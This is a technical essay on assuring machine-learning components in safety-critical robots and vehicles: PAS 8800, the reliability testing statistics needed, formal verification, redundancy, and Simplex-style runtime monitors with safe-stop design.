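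For verification, people outside the development team assemble a new dataset with extra images of difficult conditions, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. But the stated aim is to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. To show that the model meets this aim, a developer would have to relate the haze level to real fog and measure how well drivers see in it.

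### The same derivation for a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and slows by 2 m/s every second. It travels 2 m in the 1.5 s it needs to stop. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover another 2.4 m in that time. The detector therefore has to detect people from at least 4.4 m away, or 5 m with a margin.

The shorter range changes the data requirement. With a focal length equivalent to 600 pixels, a crouching worker 0.8 m tall is still 96 pixels tall at 5 m, so very small figures matter less. But a worker 1.8 m tall who steps out from behind a shelf 1 m away would be 1,080 pixels tall, too tall for an image 720 pixels high. The robot's dataset therefore needs large, partly visible people, such as a pair of legs or an arm holding a box, rather than the small, complete figures the car's dataset needs. The labelling rule changes too, since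 annotators can't draw a box around a head outside the image.

In a warehouse, rain and fog mostly disappear from the list of conditions, and reflective vests, stretch film, shadows between racks and people on ladders replace them. Hawkins can take his list of road signs from a 2016 British regulation, but no regulation lists what workers in a particular warehouse wear or how they bend to reach the bottom shelf. Somebody has to survey the site, and a new uniform can make the survey out of date.

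The permitted miss rate also changes. If a worker enters the robot's path every 500 m, a limit of one late detection per million kilometres allows one in two million encounters, which is 200 times stricter than the car's one in 10,000. The robot maker might set a less demanding goal because a collision at 2 m/s is usually less severe than one at 50 km/h, but the car's miss rate would still be the wrong starting point.

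### Stops, fleets and suppliers

A false detection of a stop sign can make a car brake unnecessarily, and another vehicle may then hit it from behind. Hawkins therefore limits false detections to 1% of frames without a stop sign. At 20 frames per second, this limit would still permit one false detection every five seconds on average, so the software that decides whether to brake can't rely on a single frame.

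For most warehouse robots, an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time. Their developers can therefore lower the detector's confidence threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer people. They can also have the robot stop whenever an image is too dark or noisy to use. A car on a motorway can't stop in its lane whenever this happens; it needs a controlled manoeuvre to a place or condition of lower risk. A robot that falls over when it loses power is closer to the car in this respect.

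Monitoring after release is harder for robot makers because their fleets are smaller. If 100,000 cars each drive for one hour a day, the manufacturer gathers 100,000 hours of data daily, while twenty robots working 16 hours a day gather 320. A dangerous condition that arises once in 10,000 hours would appear about ten times a day in the car fleet, but only about once a month among the robots. A robot maker could combine data from several customers, if they agree to share images of their staff, but this would not reveal a problem specific to one warehouse any sooner.

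Fleet size also determines the cost per machine. If collecting and checking the data costs €2 million, this adds €20 per car for 100,000 cars but €10,000 per robot for 200 robots. The robot maker would have a strong reason to use a conventional laser scanner for protection and keep the network out of the safety function.

Responsibility is more divided for robots, too. PAS 8800 requires AI developers to report the AI's known weaknesses to those responsible for the surrounding system, including any conditions in which the AI only partly meets its requirements. A car manufacturer oversees both groups, even when a supplier provides the camera. For a robot, a camera company may supply the network, the robot maker the brakes, an integrator the routes and the warehouse operator the lighting. If the camera company knows that the network misses people on ladders, the integrator needs to know too,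 so that it can keep robots out of aisles where people use ladders. The camera company, in turn, needs to know when the warehouse operator changes the lighting. A robot maker adopting PAS 8800 would need contracts that require both kinds of reporting.

### How much is left to the developer?

PAS 8800 can be criticized as vague, and ISO partly concedes this. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. It gives developers principles for building a safety argument specific to their project. Many of the requirements Hawkins lists call for "sufficient" measures or an "appropriate" combination of methods. He chose the 95% and the 0.90 himself for the example, and another team could choose different values.

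ISO's reason is convincing for thresholds. Detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames may be enough if a map also shows the sign, but 95% could be far too low for pedestrians, who are not on maps. The reason is less convincing for measurement methods. For example, a standard could require separate results for each lighting condition without setting the same pass mark for every product.

The published examples leave part of the life cycle untested. Hawkins covers only some of the requirements, assumes hardware faults are handled elsewhere, and stops before the car goes into service. He also sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field, so his example illustrates the intended use and is not an independent trial. The Fraunhofer IKS team used the life cycle to expose weaknesses in a robot arm's person detector, but left the evaluation of remedies for later.

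### The ISO 8800 series

ISO is now converting the specification into a full International Standard with several parts. Four parts are planned, according to VDA's *NAAUTO Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the German road-vehicle standards committee. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed the first two parts, still as publicly available specifications, which need less agreement than a standard. In March, ISO abandoned that version of part 2 in favour of a full standard.

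Parts 1 and 2 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 (ISO/AWI 8800-2) will contain the safety life cycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology and any use in a vehicle. Later parts can then cover particular methods, such as machine learning, and give examples.

The same working group began two technical reports on 2 June 2026, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The second could resolve some of the complaints about missing measurement methods. It is unclear whether either report counts towards the four parts. Two related standards are also being revised, and VDA expects the revision of ISO 26262 to finish during 2027 and that of ISO 21448 by mid-2028.

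Robots are still outside the scope of the new series, and the DIN entries for the two reports list only automotive committees. Robot makers are more likely to encounter similar ideas in TS 22440, which is meant for all industries. According to the ISO/IEC proposal for TS 22440, which BSI published for comment, PAS 8800 had already drawn on TR 5469, so the two projects share a source. Until TS 22440 is finished, a robot maker can use the dataset life cycle in PAS 8800 to organise its evidence, but it has to agree with the assessor on what that evidence must show.

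## How much testing would show that a learned component is reliable enough?

Suppose a robot maker and an assessor agree that a person detector may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d and SIL 2. To support a claim that the detector meets this limit using only tests, the maker would have to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

### The rule of three

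Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in any one hour, and treat the hours as independent trials. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, the tester can rule out every p that would have made this result unlikely, say less than 5% probable. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes 3 million hours of testing, which is 342 years for one robot running around the clock, or 3,000 hours for each of 1,000 robots.

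*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same factor for automated cars and notes that it grows from 3 to 9.2 if the tester wants 99.99% confidence instead of 95%. One failure during the test raises the 95% factor from 3 to 4.74, so each of the 1,000 robots would have to run about 1,700 hours longer.

The test is also hard to pass. A detector with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, almost 30 times below the limit.

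### From hours to people

A detector can miss a person only when someone is in the robot's zone, so the number of people who enter matters more than the number of hours. If people enter 10 times an hour, a PFH limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in 10 million entries. A detector that misses one entry in 1,000 would miss somebody every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times as often as the limit allows. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses the same two quantities, the PFH limit and the rate of demands, to set the permitted error of a learned distance measurement, following a method from the sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1.

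Showing a miss rate of at most one in 10 million takes 30 million entries without a miss. At 10 entries an hour, that would take 3 million hours. Testing with recordings is faster, but somebody has to mark where the people are. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling an image at €0.78 or more, based on five minutes' work at the German minimum wage of 2019. With one labelled image per entry, the total would be about €23 million. Finding 30 million entries that differ from each other would be harder than labelling them.

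The rule of three assumes independent trials, but video frames of the same person crossing the zone are not independent. At 30 frames per second, somebody who takes five seconds to cross appears in 150 frames, wearing the same clothes in the same light. A camera can record 3 million frames in 28 hours with somebody in view, but those frames contain only 20,000 crossings. If the detector finds the person in every frame, the test supports a limit of about one miss in 6,700 crossings, rather than the one in a million obtained by counting frames. Even that limit is too optimistic if the same 20 workers made all the crossings.

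For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues count one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, which they call an ad hoc assumption. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each classifier decision as one trial, however many camera samples it uses, and still regards independence as an approximation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

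### Does an hourly target fit wrong perceptions?

The standards that set the hourly limits apply them to random hardware failures, whereas a detector's misses are systematic. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland nevertheless want to apply the limits to learned components. They argue that such a component is predictable only statistically, so its errors should count towards the limit on random dangerous failures. If the hardware in the example accounts for 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ per hour, 9 × 10⁻⁷ is left for misses, or about one miss in 11 million entries.

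Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes the conventional view that systematic software failures cannot be measured as if they were random. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, under which the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". The paper still uses target rates from several standards as a rough guide to how reliable an AI system must be.

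A detector's miss rate is also harder to use in practice than a contactor's failure rate. To use the failure rate, the builder only needs to know how often the contactor switches, but the miss rate applies only to a particular mix of postures, clothing and light.

The case for a target is still stronger, mainly because the conventional alternative, rigorous development, is unavailable. It can stand in for a measured failure rate only where there are accepted techniques, and IEC 61508 has none for training data. Without a target, nobody would notice that a detector with 99.9% recall falls short by a factor of 10,000. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 also favours measurement, deriving the size of a test set for human detection from target failure rates and confidence intervals.

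The target should therefore apply to a stated site, in addition to the development requirements. It should be compared with the upper bound on the error rate, not the measured rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) similarly proposes using a bound on the error for new inputs in hazard analysis. A detector with no misses in 3,000 independent entries has a measured error of zero, but the analysis should assume one miss in 1,000.

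### Starting from prior knowledge

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior, and after a test without failures the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

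Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lowest rate that is physically plausible. Of all the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this prior has only two points. After n trials without a failure, it puts probability θ on the goal ε and the rest on the claimed limit p. The confidence that the true rate is below p is then

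θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the robot, let p be 10⁻⁶ per hour and ε be 10⁻⁸. Reaching 95% confidence then takes:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 50% | 2.97 million |
| 10% | 5.19 million |

Strong prior knowledge cuts the test to a quarter of the length required by the rule of three, which is still 86 years for one robot, while weak prior knowledge makes it longer. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for the claim that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Supporting this claim takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method, 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

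The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A network that is itself the safety function has no such subsystem to support the figure. The method also cannot justify a claim better than ε, however long the test.

A single failure can cancel the whole advantage of prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with 90% prior confidence, supporting a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile takes 3.88 billion miles if there has been one fatality. Without the fatality, the formula above gives about 186 million. After a fatality, the most pessimistic prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would almost never have a fatal accident, so a single one is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

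A long run of successful tests is weaker evidence of reliability if the results may be correlated, because the run may reflect the correlation rather than a low failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can even become less confident after a favourable test.

### Learning from robots in service

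Robots in service accumulate operating hours without a test budget. According to Braband and Schäbe, a "proven in use" argument requires 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, totals they say are hard to reach in practice. The SIL 4 figure comes from applying the rule of three to that level's upper limit on the failure rate. The same calculation for SIL 1 gives only 300,000 hours, a tenth of their figure.

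These hours count only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the robot fails to detect a person who then walks past unharmed, its log will not show the miss, and the operator would need a second record, such as laser scanner data, to find it. Even a log of all errors may be inadequate if it does not distinguish misses from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

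Experience at one site is only partly valid at another. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million. Moving a robot to a new warehouse with different shelving or work clothes could raise a similar doubt.

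An operator can also expand a fleet in stages, using the safe operation of a few robots as evidence for releasing more. Ten robots running for a year without a dangerous failure give 87,600 hours and an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the true rate were that high, 100 robots would have about 30 dangerous failures in the following year. Staging limits the harm from a bad detector, but the early stages provide little evidence that the detector meets a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so people need other protection in the meantime.

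### Testing rare conditions on purpose

Most random tests cover easy cases. TR 5469 recommends including rare events with severe consequences in the test data in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is by a crouching worker and all the detector's misses occur in these entries. To stay within one miss in 10 million entries overall, the detector may miss at most one crouching worker in 10,000. Testers can show this with 30,000 varied crouching entries instead of 30 million ordinary ones.

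The saving depends on a correct estimate of how often workers crouch and on the assumption that the detector never misses anyone standing upright. Upright people make up 99.9% of entries, so proving that assumption by testing would again take about 30 million entries. For this reason, Gottschalk and colleagues refuse to leave out apparently harmless scenes. They point out that fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that people would not consider dangerous.

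Targeted testing is therefore much more useful for rejecting a detector than for proving it good enough. A few hundred tests with crouching workers may be enough to reveal that a detector misses one in 50 of them.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a defined set. Leading tools calculate the range that each layer's outputs can take when the inputs vary within given limits. If the final range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, they divide the problem into smaller cases and repeat the calculation for each.

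*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verification tool in the main part of the competition proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. One set of problems concerns networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, so engineers can state a requirement for whole ranges of flight conditions. A small network that sets a robot's speed limit from its load and arm position could be similar.

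The competition's image networks are larger, but the properties are much narrower. Most require that the classification of one particular picture stays the same if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. The main part includes networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify very small pictures, and an additional part includes one with 138 million. The problem closest to person detection is to check whether at least one box from a cut-down object detector still finds the same object after a small disturbance to a picture of 52 × 52 pixels.

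Proofs also require giving up some accuracy and take computing time. In one set of tests, a network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5% of pictures correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, the verifier could prove stability for only 66.0% of the pictures. For the corresponding network with a permitted change of 8/255, 57.2% were classified correctly and 35.5% could be proved stable. Across six networks, 5% of the attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Some tools in a verification competition also gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, in 94 cases for the fourth-placed tool and in one for the winner, so a developer would also need evidence that the verifier itself is reliable.

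The competition's problems on camera movement cover shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the 5 cm that a mobile robot driving at 1.5 m/s moves between frames. A proof about one picture of a worker also does not extend to pictures of other workers. Formal verification can replace testing for small networks with few, measurable inputs, but for a person detector it only adds evidence that the detector's output is stable under small changes to selected pictures.

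### Two detectors instead of one

Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing the most. If two detectors each miss one entry in 1,000 and the robot stops when either sees a person, the function fails only when both miss the same entry. If their misses are independent, this happens once in a million entries (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, it happens about once in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 0.1). Both rates exceed the target of one in 10 million, the second by a factor of 1,000.

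Gottschalk and colleagues give the general formula for two detectors with the same small miss rate p:

p(both) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With p = 10⁻³, even ρ = 0.01 gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the rate for independent detectors.

The team measured ρ, the correlation between two networks' errors, for pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same pictures. Training them on separate pictures reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using different architectures made almost no difference. For the letters, a correlation of 0.58 and an error rate of 10.4% mean that both networks are wrong about 6.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. Special training could remove the correlation,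 but it made the individual networks worse. Viewing three-dimensional digits from different directions worked better than the other methods, but still not well enough.

These were simple tasks, but object detectors have the same problem. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested several in a driving simulator, counting both misses and false detections as errors. One detector was wrong in 19.4% of cases, two of different designs were both wrong in 9.6%, and five of different designs were all wrong in 4.4%. If five detectors as good as the first failed independently, they would all be wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. One detector run on five camera views was wrong on all five in 9.7% of cases, no better than two designs sharing one camera. Closely related designs also shared more errors than dissimilar ones.

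Outside robotics, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of AI models on several datasets and found positively correlated errors in all 498 combinations. Developers should therefore expect models to miss some of the same cases unless they can show otherwise. To reduce this overlap, TR 5469 recommends different teams, labelling rules and sensors besides different training data, but gives no figure for how much this helps.

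Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation between the detectors takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which for the robot is again around 30 million entries. If independence were certain, each detector would only have to show a miss rate of about one in 3,200, which takes some 11,700 entries without a miss.

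## Can the learned part be kept outside the safety function?

Showing by tests alone that a person detector meets PL d takes about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. Engineers usually avoid this by keeping the learned component out of the safety function. The network performs the robot's task, and a simpler safety layer slows or stops the robot when necessary. Engineers can build and certify that layer by conventional methods. This approach can work well for hazards that depend on speed, force or distance, because the safety layer can measure those, but it works poorly for hazards that depend on what the robot is carrying or what the people around it are doing.

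### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement is known as Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while it was running. Crenshaw (2008) traces the general principle to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

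*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that she has proved correct. She lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. A small verified routine then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

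Robot motions are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight control software was new and complex, while the secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

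A Simplex system has a normal controller, a back-up controller and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats this switch as central to run-time protection for learned controllers, and points out that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities. For example, a robot's learned policy could stack crates even if its back-up controller can only brake.

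### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch while the back-up can still prevent the accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a mobile robot at a distance d from a fixed obstacle, the braking distance v² / (2b) must not exceed d, where v is the speed and b the deceleration. The food-factory robot, with v = 1.5 m/s and b = 1.5 m/s², brakes in 0.75 m. But a monitor that switched at exactly 0.75 m would be too late, because it checks only at intervals and the learned policy may accelerate in between. If the interval is T and the greatest possible acceleration is a, the monitor has to ask whether the robot could still stop after one more interval of the worst possible command:

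vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / (2b) ≤ d

With T = 0.1 s and a = 1 m/s², the left side is about 1.01 m. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot, the builder has to add the distance that person could cover.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the back-up manoeuvre while the robot is running. Calculating the states in advance becomes intractable for complicated machines, and a simulation is only as good as its model of the brakes and the floor. In traditional Simplex, both the back-up and the monitor must be trustworthy. Mehmood et al. (2021) describe a variant in which even the back-up can be unverified, because the monitor checks the back-up's planned commands at run time and keeps a stored sequence to fall back on.

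The designer also has to decide when to return control to the normal controller. If control returns as soon as the condition is met again, the robot may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators. A latched design keeps the back-up in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person pressing reset.

### The patterns in TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 describes three architectures for systems with learned components, which developers can combine:

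| Pattern | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up | A monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a conventional controller or cuts the power | The monitor reacts in time and the back-up can still reach a safe state |
| Supervision | A conventional function keeps the learned component's commands within limits | Engineers can define safe limits in terms of things the robot measures |
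| Redundancy | Several learned components vote, or the system combines their outputs | The components seldom make the same mistake |

Egawa and Mariani present redundancy as the option for cases where neither a back-up nor limits are available. Redundancy assumes that different networks fail independently. For person detection, this is harder to defend than the assumptions behind the other two options, because different networks often miss the same people.

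TR 5469 also permits a learned monitor, but the developer then has to justify its independence from the component it watches. This requires much of the testing that the split was meant to avoid.

Supervision has a different weakness. If the limits are too simple and too tight, the learned component ends up behaving like the limiter and adds little.

### A mobile arm with certified limits

Suppose a learned policy controls a robot arm on a wheeled base, sending motion commands to the wheels and joints ten times a second. A separate safety controller reads certified speed sensors, force sensors and a laser scanner. The builder could limit the speed to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m, following Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering*. The scanner can't recognise people, so the safety controller treats every unexpected object as a person.

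If the policy commands 1.5 m/s when a person is 1.8 m away, the safety controller supervises it by reducing the command to 1.0 m/s. As a back-up, the controller cuts motor power if the measured speed still stays too high or the gripper exceeds the permitted force.

Limiting the command isn't enough, because the robot doesn't change speed instantly. Slowing from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes about 0.42 m, so the safety controller has to start slowing the robot at least 2.42 m from the person to be within the limit at 2 m. More generally, TR 5469 says that limits for a moving system have to take into account its state as well as the latest command.

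None of this requires understanding the policy. The builder can replace the policy with a larger one without changing the stop calculation, as long as the hardware and load stay the same.

### What the builder has to prove

Under IEC 61508, a builder must meet several conditions to treat a controller as outside the safety function. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces a summary from IEC, according to which the builder must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures of the controller and keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system. The builder must also assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour and show that the assumed rate is realistic.

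Independence means that nothing the learned part does, and no fault in it, can impair the safety layer. A shared power supply is acceptable if losing power stops the robot safely. Shared memory is a problem if a crash in the policy's software can overwrite the speed limit. Timing matters too, because a monitor that has to wait for the network to finish its calculation may react too late. If the safety layer relied on the policy's camera, glare that made the camera fail would affect both. The layer can pass data from its own scanner to the policy, provided that nothing flows back and the scanner is dependable enough by itself.

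Designers sometimes give up this independence to make the robot less cautious. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, warn against letting the uncertified part signal to the safety layer that a situation is safe. A learned classifier that mutes a light curtain for pallets does this. Koopman et al. also reject the argument that the uncertified computer will stop transmitting when it fails, because a timer can keep sending the "alive" signal after the rest of the software has crashed.

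The robot must be able to reach a safe state from wherever it might be, and standing still isn't always safe. Negri's limits also prohibit the robot from staying in restricted zones, so stopping in front of a fire exit would violate them. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing, and a humanoid that stops may fall over.

Stopping the robot can also do harm. Suppose its base carries a crate whose centre of gravity is 0.6 m up and 0.15 m behind its front edge. If the crate can't slide, it tips when the deceleration exceeds 9.81 × 0.15 / 0.6 ≈ 2.5 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² would keep the base from hitting a person in front of the robot, but the crate could fall on them. Hobbs and colleagues report that, for the same reason, the developers of an automatic system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives ranked "do no harm" above "prevent collisions".

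Finally, the builder has to know how often the policy will create situations in which the safety layer must act. If the layer fails to respond to one dangerous approach in 100,000, for example because of very dark clothing, then 200 dangerous approaches a day lead to about one failure every 16 months, however low the calculated PFH of the electronics is. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat run-time protection as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

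### Built examples

Nesti and colleagues completely separated the learned part from the safety monitor on a small rover. They used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer between separate operating systems, to give each side its own processors, memory and devices. One side ran a neural network that steered the rover, while the other read the lidar, ran the monitor and controlled the motors. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered the stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle.

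The prototype is not certified, and its side zones do not fully separate safety from the learned part. The team validated the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s but made the side zones smaller, because larger ones would have caused too many false stops in a corridor 2 m wide. It considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s. Safety at the sides therefore depends on a speed limit within the untrusted network. The team also simulated an attack that multiplies the network's speed command, which would remove that limit.

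The monitor also uses very little of the lidar data. It reduces the data to three distances and discards every point more than 0.5 m above the ground, which is the rover's height. On a mobile arm with a gripper at 1.2 m, the same filter would discard the points from a person leaning across a table.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses between several back-up controllers while a mobile robot is moving. This enlarges the range of states in which the learned controller can stay in control. In the paper's tests, the system remained safe under injected faults and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

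For industrial arms, the closest example is a design that Fraunhofer IKS developed for Hitachi. A simulated arm had to move a cube to a target while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. The team trained the motion planner by trial and error, listed the ways it could fail, and chose a run-time countermeasure for each relevant risk. Together, these countermeasures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* and note that there has been little work on such architectures for learned controllers.

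In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each countermeasure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*. The arm completed fewer tasks because the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have managed safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS calls the loss of productivity acceptable but gives no rates on its project page. It also says that the envelope turns the unreliable planner into a dependable subsystem, but the simulations can't establish that, because even 10,000 independent scenarios without a collision would only support an upper limit of about one collision per 3,300 scenarios.

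### Harm within the permitted limits

Koopman and colleagues suggest checking a split by imagining that the uncertified part knows the whole design and is trying to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, it is safety-relevant and has to meet a correspondingly high standard.

The mobile arm fails this test even if its safety layer works perfectly. The policy could make the arm hand somebody a tray straight from an oven, while moving at 0.2 m/s and with hardly any force. The arm could also put a heavy box on the edge of a shelf, or hold a knife with the blade pointing at the person reaching for it. In each case, the speed, force and distance that the safety layer measures would be within its limits.

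EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a real accident of this kind from 2018, when a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to the article, nobody had designed the safety system with the robot's cargo in mind.

Builders can still address many of these hazards with conventional measures. A temperature sensor in the gripper could block the hot tray. A product database could keep aerosol cans away from the robot, and a height limit could prevent top-heavy loads. Each measure works because somebody identified the hazard beforehand and found a simple quantity or rule that captures it.

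Other hazards are difficult to reduce to a measurement. A laser scanner detects a ladder as a few thin objects near the floor, whether or not somebody is standing on it. The robot may then brush against the ladder at a permitted speed and with a permitted force, which could be enough to make the person fall. To recognise the danger, the robot would have to recognise a person on a ladder, which would probably require learned perception.

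### Should AI ever carry safety responsibility?

EHS Today argues that the learned part should always stay outside the safety function. A learned system can misread an unusual situation, and nobody may be able to explain why. In a 3,000-pound vehicle, an error like a chatbot's invented answer could injure someone. The article calls for defined, verifiable logic to monitor proximity, speed and emergency conditions, even when the navigation system is wrong. For site-specific hazards, it relies on a risk assessment before installation.

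The argument for keeping AI out of the safety function is convincing where a simple measurement captures the hazard, since a learned component would add uncertainty and little benefit. It is less convincing for a person on a ladder, because excluding AI does not remove that hazard. Either the site keeps robots and ladders apart, or people depend on the learned policy to avoid the ladder even though no one has assessed whether it does.

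Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose a compromise for cars in *Certified Control*. The complex main controller uses sensor data it cannot forge as evidence that its next action is safe, and a small trusted monitor checks this evidence without doing any perception of its own. For a robot, the evidence might be distance readings showing that the path is clear, but it is harder to imagine readings that would prove nobody is on a ladder.

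A more readily available option is to add a learned detector that can slow or stop the robot but never override the certified limits. If it misses the person on the ladder, the robot is no less safe than it would have been without the detector, unless people have come to rely on it. TR 5469 places AI outside the safety function, at usage level C, if it clearly reduces risk further and its failure is not critical. But the builder can't count on the detector to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. If the risk is too high without it, the detector is part of the safety function, and the builder needs evidence of its miss rate, even though the split was meant to make that evidence unnecessary.

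## What happens when stopping safely depends on a learned component?

A safety layer outside the learned component works only if it can bring the robot to a safe state without relying on that component. Two recent designs do not meet this condition. A walking humanoid falls when its power is cut, so it can stop safely only by using its balance controller, which developers now often train in simulation. In a loading dock designed by NVIDIA, a neural network's output determines when a forklift's onboard protection is off.

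### A robot that needs power to stand still

Agility Robotics encountered the problem with its humanoid Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version whose external safety controller made the robot fall if communication failed. Agility later put a safety PLC on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a standstill before cutting power, rather than cutting it at once as a category 0 stop does. Digit's motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

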